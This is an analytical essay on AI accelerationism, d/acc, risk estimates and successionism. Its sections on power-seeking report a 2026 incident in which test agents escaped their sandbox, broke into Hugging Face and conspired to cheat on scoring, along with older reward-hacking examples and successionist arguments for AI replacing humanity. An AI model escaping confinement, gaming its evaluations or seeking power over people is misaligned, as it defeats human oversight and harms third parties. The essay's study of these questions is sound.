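In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023) starts from the finding that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from school and work to health and settling conflicts. He argues that AI would give everyone more intelligence to draw on. Each child would have an endlessly patient tutor and each scientist a collaborator, and military commanders would get better advice, which he expects to reduce deaths in war. He concludes that we have a moral obligation to our children and our future to develop AI. He dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill people as a category error because, he says, a machine is not alive and doesn't want anything.

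Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, objects that it lists the achievements of human intelligence but leaves out the weapons. If AI magnifies what people can do, it also magnifies their ability to make weapons, and governments that go to war often want to kill a lot of people. Jacobs also notes that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when it is a tutor but as mere code when he discusses its dangers. Andreessen could answer that a tutor can behave compassionately without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning a machine could behave dangerously without wanting anything.

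Andreessen's essay also offers a theory of why people call for regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers got rich from it. In the AI debate, he argues, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and free, open-source systems. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much bigger. The argument is a good reason to look closely at who would benefit from a proposed rule, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen himself accepts that motives don't settle the matter. His own firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, so he has a financial interest in light regulation.

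Four months later, Andreessen (2023) made the broader argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. His examples include the high-yield farming of the Green Revolution, invented in response to starvation, and vaccines, invented in response to pandemics. This record is impressive, and pessimists tend to forget it. But inventions often needed help from governments. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because countries signed a treaty against the chemicals that were destroying it. Also, in every case Andreessen lists, enough people survived the problem to work on the solution.

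He also writes that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and calls preventable deaths of this kind a form of murder. Given the earlier figures for deaths caused by delay, slowing AI would lead to more deaths on balance only if it barely reduced the risk of extinction. His standard for murder is also too broad, since it would apply to a billionaire who buys a yacht instead of funding cancer research.

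Andreessen's best evidence that caution can kill is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. The United States built only a fraction of them, and Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. Power stations burned coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Longtermists should take this seriously, since the opponents of nuclear power also thought they were preventing a catastrophe. But engineers in other countries could study the Chernobyl accident and build safer reactors, while longtermists fear that the worst AI catastrophe might leave no one able to learn from it.

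Andreessen also argues that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else. This argument is weaker than he thinks, because the owners of an AI company would also bear only a tiny share of the harm if their product killed everybody. They would lose only their own lives out of eight billion. A company that responds only to its own gains and losses will therefore take too much of this kind of risk.

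### Markets, variety and mistakes

Both manifestos use the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. Prices convey some of that knowledge. Sellers who misjudge what people want lose customers, and they either learn or go out of business. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that in a hierarchy one corrupt or misinformed person at the top can spoil everything below.

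They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. Suppose half the firms in a market are not growing and half are growing by 20 per cent a year, so that average growth is 10 per cent. After a year the faster firms make up about 55 per cent of the market, and the average has risen to about 11 per cent, although no firm has changed what it does. If every firm had started at 10 per cent, the average would have stayed there. Regulators who make all companies work the same way remove the variation that the market needs to improve.

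The argument for trying many designs and learning from the failures is hard to fault for phones or restaurants, where people can keep the best result and discard the rest. Longtermists reply that it assumes somebody is left to learn from a failure. Suppose a hundred laboratories each build a different kind of superintelligence, and each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If a failure could harm only the laboratory responsible, the other 99 or so would carry on and learn from it. But one failure is enough to kill everybody, so each additional design adds to the danger, and the chance that humanity survives all hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

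Market discipline has a related weakness. It works when customers who suffer from a bad product stop buying it, but a rogue AI or an engineered virus would mostly harm people who are not the developer's customers.

Accelerationists have a strong answer to the argument about irreversible errors, which is that central control can also fail irreversibly. If one world authority held all the most powerful AI and turned tyrannical, nobody could correct it, and longtermists themselves count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. So the argument doesn't support central control in general, and it matters which mistake is more likely. Dispersing a technology protects people against a bad ruler but leaves them exposed if any single owner can use it to destroy everyone else. Accelerationists can also hope that AI will fail in small ways first, so that developers learn from minor mistakes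 before they can make serious ones.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, think the choice between caution and speed is largely an illusion. They founded Mechanize. In its launch announcement, reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*, the company promises virtual workplaces and training data for "the full automation of the economy". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain, and say the stream will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

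Their evidence is that inventions tend to arrive as soon as the groundwork for them exists. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. The Spanish and the Aztecs had developed apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power for such a model became available.

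They consider two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Governments were able to restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and to forbid human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage. They argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no substitute, and they expect AI that replaces workers completely to be such a technology.

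Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, calls this doctrine technocalvinism, after John Calvin's belief that God decides who will be saved before they are born. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. He adds that AI arrived early because people chose to speed it up. Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says that household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced what people bought.

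The historical cases don't all point the same way:

| Technology | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | An American and a Frenchman independently found the same process in 1886 | Stopping one inventor achieves little |
| The wheel | The Aztecs put wheels on toys but built no carts | A society can leave a useful invention unused |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports, and smugglers took the designs abroad | National bans leak |
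| Strong encryption | American controls collapsed within five years in the 1990s | Software is very hard to contain |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, and many others that could build them have not | Treaties can limit a decisive technology but not abolish it |
| Solar power | Governments subsidised it for decades before it could compete | Public money can change which technology comes first |

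Drago also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, Barnett and his co-authors can say that it can't have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is partly fair. They do state their test in general terms, and nuclear weapons clearly pass it, but very few other technologies do, so the theory rests on a handful of cases.

The more serious problem is that the inevitability argument doesn't support speed. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can delay a technology, and delay is all that most advocates of a pause want. If research makes AI safer each year, arriving at the valley floor ten years later could matter enormously. Inevitability also makes their own work less important. If others would have automated the economy anyway, Mechanize can bring its benefits forward only a little, just as a company that refuses to take part can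 postpone the harm only a little. The founders therefore need a separate argument that full automation is desirable, and they offer one, based on material abundance and on cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of people alive now. Most of the disagreement is about that argument and the risks it leaves out. (The founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress and effects. When Besiroglu announced his move, the head of PauseAI US called him a traitor, as Fortune reported.)

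### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen's manifesto within weeks in "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that AI calls for unusual care. He named his position d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Its core is the longtermists' principle of differential technological development, to which Buterin adds a strong distrust of central authority.

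Vitalik Buterin argues that freedom depends on how easy it is to defend oneself. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped it remain a democracy. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest takes over, or they accept a protector who keeps power permanently. He rejects e/acc because it does nothing about this danger, and he rejects safety through surveillance because the risk often comes from central authorities themselves. He cites Covid-19, which may have originated in government-funded research and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne.

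In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes the technologies he would speed up. To defend against pandemics, he wants better indoor air, sewage monitoring, cheap tests, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. He wants secure chips and software mathematically proven to work as intended, which would protect against hacking. To counter manipulation, he favours prediction markets and Community Notes, the Twitter system that attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful. He prefers AI tools that people direct over AI agents that act alone, and he hopes that brain-computer interfaces will eventually make humans part of any superintelligence.

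The criticism of d/acc that impressed Buterin most came from people in AI safety, who said it would take too long. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, the defences won't be ready in time, and someone has to slow down the dangerous part. Buterin had avoided this question in 2023, but he gave a two-stage answer in the 2025 essay.

His first choice is legal liability. If users were liable for the damage their AI does, they would want systems that stay under their control. Companies that build AI or offer it as a service could be liable too, since they can afford to pay. His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Everyone who runs a server or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it.

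If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would fit every industrial AI chip with a component that stops it from running unless it receives a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Each signature would work for all the chips in the world or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The scheme would not cover ordinary laptops. If there were warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage, the world would cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

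This proposal is more specific than most proposals for a pause, and it would burden developers little until someone used it. He prefers it to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States wins the race and then forces China to accept limits, because his own would bind everyone equally. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with his distrust of central power, since any one of the three bodies could shut down nearly all the world's AI by refusing to sign. It also depends on the warning signs appearing in time and on all three bodies recognising them.

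Buterin criticises a Californian AI bill for applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent one for $6 million. Cheap training is also a problem for limits on hardware, but he replies that the first systems of any new kind need a great deal of computing power, so cutting it by 90 per cent or more would still matter. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so he sees both measures as ways to gain time for the defences.

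### Whether e/acc is a kind of longtermism

Accelerationists can sound much like the longtermists they mock. Verdon and bayeslord want consciousness to spread to the stars. Andreessen thinks the Earth could hold 50 billion people, with far more on other planets, yet he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology and life. Bostrom's calculation about the Virgo Supercluster is based on a similar picture of the future.

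Verdon probably counts as a longtermist, at least in the mild sense. Andreessen is harder to classify because most of the benefits he lists would go to people alive now and their children.

Verdon would be an unusual longtermist, however. He measures success by how much intelligence there is and how much energy it uses, whereas most longtermists care about how well lives go. His measure would rate a galaxy of brilliant but miserable minds highly, though most longtermists would consider it terrible. He also believes that the universe is already heading the right way, but the case for longtermism depends on people now being able to affect the far future. If physics guarantees a great civilisation among the stars, this generation can only make it arrive slightly earlier.

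If physics does not guarantee this, Verdon's goal becomes a reason for caution. Bostrom's arithmetic on delay then implies that someone who hopes for a civilisation that lasts a billion years should accept a long wait to make it slightly more likely. To pursue that goal at the greatest possible speed, Verdon has to hold that speed makes humanity safer or that the risk from AI is extremely close to zero.

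### What became of the movement

In 2023 investors and founders were adding "e/acc" to their social media profiles. By 2026 the label had largely disappeared from Twitter and technology podcasts, and Verdon was running Extropic, a company that designs computer hardware.

One explanation is that the movement, which began as a rebellion against regulators and effective altruists, got what it wanted. Andreessen moved his support to Donald Trump's campaign in 2024, partly because of President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopaedia article on his essay. After Trump won, people with money and political office took up the cause of light regulation, and they had little need for an online movement that parodied effective altruism.

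Another explanation is that AI became ordinary. Believing in it set people apart when it was new, but not once chatbots were common in offices. The public mood had also soured, as students worried about finding jobs and software founders found their products easy to copy. Both explanations could be true, but the first fits better with how well the ideas have survived without the name. For example, Mechanize's founders argue for full automation without calling it e/acc, and on 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm re-released the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

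## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and who must prove it

Guillaume Verdon puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at or near zero. In 2020, Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years. Because of that difference, two people with the same values could disagree about whether to delay AI. Suppose both count only people alive today. On the earlier figures for deaths caused by delay, waiting a year for superintelligence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. That is about a thirteenth of the risk Ord estimates, and a reduction of that size seems possible. If Verdon is right, the risk is too small for any delay to be worthwhile.

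Several leading figures have since given estimates at least as high as Ord's. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for the deep learning behind today's AI, said in 2023 that his invention had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of destroying humanity, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that by September 2026 he was telling the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a figure of about 50 per cent in Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, says about 80 per cent, according to Alexander. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and runs an AI company,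 is not worried.

These people are estimating different things. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave even odds of "doom" shortly after human-level AI arrives. Nobody can calculate any of these figures from past cases, because there are none.

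### What AI researchers say when asked

Journalists tend to quote the most alarmed people, so a survey gives a better idea of what AI researchers think. Katja Grace's research project has run the longest series of such surveys, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports that about 10 per cent replied. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

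AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out three versions of the main question, and each respondent received one at random. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version covered only cases in which people could not control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The median answer to the general version was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

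Campaigners often simplify this result. On the programme behind TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 10 per cent refers to extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier round and regretted it, said the survey encouraged baseless speculation because it didn't specify how AI would cause these outcomes. Grace replied that it is worth finding out whether researchers think the risk is real.

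A low response rate could also distort the result. In the worst case, everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was below 10 per cent, and only about 4 per cent of the people invited put it at 10 per cent or more, compared with half the respondents. That is unlikely, because the invitations didn't mention risk. In the 2023 round, respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else.

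It is harder to know whether people mean the numbers they write down. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower than other respondents did. Grace answers that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That is plausible, but the survey's respondents were inconsistent elsewhere too. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, yet their median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2098. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives little reason to put the risk at 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30.

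The respondents also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than today, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent chose slower. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can consider a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about deepfakes.

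Other expert estimates are for much smaller disasters. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things continue as they are. Losses of $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, were enough to count as catastrophic.

### Where the two sides part

Argument alone has not brought the estimates much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people worried about AI and sceptics, most of them forecasters with good records, to work out together why they disagreed. After months of work, neither group had changed its estimates much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

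In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each opinion into a chain of premises, then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises that clashed. If settling one clash would also resolve another, they counted only the underlying one.

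| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy typify the disagreement. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more while the system rewrites itself. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve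 gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Podcast guests are not a random sample, and they often leave their values unstated, though Koçak and colleagues tried to infer the missing premises. A more serious limitation is that the guests mostly discussed whether a catastrophe will happen, and values matter more when people decide how much risk to accept, as Bostrom's two papers on timing show. Still, Verdon and Ord could argue at length about the value of future people without addressing the main reason they disagree about AI.

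### Why an AI might seek power

The best-known argument for a high estimate begins with the observation that power is useful for almost any purpose. An AI that has to cure a disease or win a lawsuit can do it better with more money and computers, and can't do it at all if somebody switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070:

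1. People will be able to build, at an affordable price, powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

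Thorstad objects that the usual defences of steps 3 and 4 move from the weak claim that power would help an AI achieve many goals to the very strong claim that the AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An AI may have other goals that stop it from seizing power. Money would help Thorstad achieve his goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that seeks some power need not seek enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

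One defence of the strong claim is that training often produces goals that nobody intended. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block, and it learned to stand the red block on its end. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That refusal is weak evidence, since a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a long task.

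The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The average is over the different goals the agent might have. Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots, where it can stay put or move between them, and the shutdown state and the two spots are assigned rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in random order. The shutdown state has a power of 2, the average reward, while the room has a power of about 2.7, because the robot can pick the better spot. A patient robot would choose to shut down in only two of the six possible orders, and if the room had 99 spots, in only one in a hundred. Turner and colleagues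 prove a general version of this result, and conjecture that capable agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad points out that keeping options open falls far short of taking over the world, and that an AI devoted to saving whales would want options too. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Finally, developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Most random rearrangements of a person's values would lead them to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the road, but that doesn't mean most people are potential robbers.

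These objections are convincing against the theorem as a proof of catastrophe, but they don't show that AI is safe. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. He also holds those arguments to a high standard by asking whether a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. If companies run millions of agents, a few dangerous ones could be enough to cause a catastrophe, unless the others can stop them, as LeCun expects they can.

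### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know of this, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

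This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than the stacked blocks. The agents had a trivial goal, and they broke into another company's computers to get a good score. The break-in also counts against Thorstad's reassurance about moral understanding, since models this capable could presumably have explained why hacking a stranger is wrong. But the reports do not describe an attempt to keep power or to hurt anyone, and an agent that cheats in a test may stop once it has its score.

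An AI's ability to hack a company does not show that it could kill everybody. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks the attempt would probably fail, because one step at the wrong temperature or in the wrong order can ruin it. If making such a virus were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. His argument is strong against today's systems but weaker against a superintelligence, for which drug design might be easy.

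### How fast AI will improve

The hope that people will learn from small AI failures before large ones depends on AI improving gradually. Many of the most worried people instead expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI researchers, and so on. An explosion depends on each round of improvement shortening the next. If the first round takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If new ideas get harder to find as fast as the researchers get better, each round still takes a year, and there is no explosion.

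Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about the latest systems, but they also work with colleagues who expect those systems to transform the world.

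The most important recent evidence comes from METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. On 5 November 2026 they reported that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", because Anthropic had redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell how much.

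Even if METR's figure is exactly right, it doesn't settle the matter. A single doubling of speed would fit ten years of progress into five, which would leave governments much less time but would not be an explosion. To tell a single doubling from an explosion, outsiders would need to see whether the pace keeps rising as the systems improve. The kind of data that was redacted could help them do so.

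### Who has to prove what

Critics of the worried camp often say that its central claim is not scientific. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims so that these don't turn into religious arguments. Irving's estimate of 50 per cent seems open to this criticism, because he doesn't expect it to fall below 10 or rise above 90 before humanity either makes it through or doesn't.

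Nobody can safely test the opposite claim either, because the only conclusive test of whether a superintelligence would spare humanity is to build one. But people can test many of the intermediate steps, such as whether agents break out of secure environments, whether further training stops them, and whether an AI can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Khlaaf's criticism fairly applies to anyone whose estimate of the risk would stay high whatever such tests found, and equally to an accelerationist who put the risk at zero before the attack on Hugging Face and still does.

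Supporters of precaution want developers to show that their systems are safe because, as Yampolskiy says, there is no second chance after extinction. But nobody could meet this demand if it were applied strictly. Yampolskiy compares a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine, so requiring such a guarantee would amount to banning the technology permanently. Accelerationists would rather put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, and Andreessen cites nuclear power as a case where precaution did great harm. Thorstad, who is not an accelerationist, also thinks governments would need a much stronger argument than they have heard to justify the attention they now pay to existential risk from AI. LeCun thinks restrictions are dangerous too, because he sees the biggest threat as a few organisations controlling the AI through which everyone gets their information.

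Neither side can prove its case, so governments have to decide without proof. AI Impacts makes this point in defence of its survey, since a government that rushes a technology is guessing about the future as much as one that regulates it. How much evidence a government needs should depend on how much would be lost by adopting the measure. If a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and outside testing of AI systems would remove a thousandth of that risk, the tests would save 340 American lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.4 billion, so even this sceptic should support the tests if they cost less. On the earlier figures for delay, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowered the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, which is far more risk than the sceptic believes exists. Anyone who proposes such a halt for the sake of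 people now alive needs good reasons to think there is that much risk to remove.

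## Whether AI may replace humanity

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, whereas nearly everyone who estimates the risk of human extinction from AI assumes that extinction would be a catastrophe. Some successionists start from the same impersonal ethics that leads many longtermists to favour caution.

If an asteroid killed everyone, the Earth might never have another civilisation, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone could carry on and perhaps settle the galaxy. This difference matters to someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it prevents an enormous number of good future lives, since AIs might live such lives instead.

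### From welfare to succession

The reasoning has four premises:

1. AI systems can be conscious, and their lives can go well or badly.
2. A given amount of welfare counts equally whether a human or an AI has it.
3. AIs could have far more welfare than humans, because the same resources could support many more of them.
4. AIs in charge of the future would bring such lives about.

If all four are true and only total welfare matters, the best future may not require human survival. (An impersonal ethics can include more than welfare. The people Parfit expected to mourn the loss of science, art and justice would want to know whether the AIs had any.)

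Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time, but only 10^23 biological ones. Someone who maximised expected welfare would prefer a one in a trillion chance of the simulated population to a guarantee of the biological one, because the expected number of lives is a thousand times larger.

But humans could create digital minds too, so a successionist has to show that a future run by AIs would contain better lives than one run by humans.

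A good future for AIs would not normally require human extinction. If humans kept one ten-thousandth of the galaxy's resources, AIs could still have 99.99 per cent of the welfare they would have had alone, so even by strict utilitarian standards, human extinction would bring almost no benefit. The interests of humans and AIs would seriously conflict only if people used their power to keep AIs few or confined, or if protecting people meant giving up the chance of a much larger AI population.

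### Other routes to succession

Nick Land is enthusiastic about the end of humanity for reasons unrelated to welfare. In an essay quoted by Science and Culture, the philosopher Vincent Lê explains that Land is committed to knowing reality as it is, even if that knowledge is inhuman. Land would presumably keep his view even if there were evidence that the AIs that replaced humanity were miserable.

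Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, cares about consciousness. But like Verdon and other members of e/acc, he does not care whether it is human. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, where he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He argued that if AI can carry the flame further, people should let it. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a big AI company told the reporter that he would accept human extinction because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which have learned from human writing.

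Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), uses evolution to argue that people should accept AI as their successor. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that he said in 2023 that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone. He reasons that humans succeeded earlier species and that it is arrogant to think the human form should last for ever.

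In an interview reported in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Sutton compares making AI to having children, and says parents would not want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. He adds that human extinction would be OK if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The history of evolution gives no reason to think that it is, because one species can replace another without making the universe better. The economist Robin Hanson also calls AIs descendants in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), and wants people to leave them free to choose what they become.

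Children, however, rarely kill their parents, and parents can call the police if a child becomes dangerous. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* makes a more personal objection. Its writer would never agree to kill or sterilise family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, but would accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. Attachment to family probably explains why most people find succession repugnant. A utilitarian can call that attachment a bias, but will then have to say the same about most of what people feel for their families.

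### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs. He considers utilitarians more dangerous than admirers of evolution because concern for welfare sounds kind, so they can argue for their view openly. By contrast, an xAI employee who posted accelerationist opinions soon announced that he had lost his job over his posts about AI.

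Some of Hendrycks's evidence concerns personal ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of two central effective altruist organisations. Karnofsky is now a strategist at Anthropic and married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on its AI's personality, was once married to MacAskill. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists hold leading alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

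He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he thinks would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

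Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit the power of AIs. A utilitarian employee who thought the limits would mean trillions fewer happy AI lives might accept some risk of extinction and release a system able to overturn the vote.

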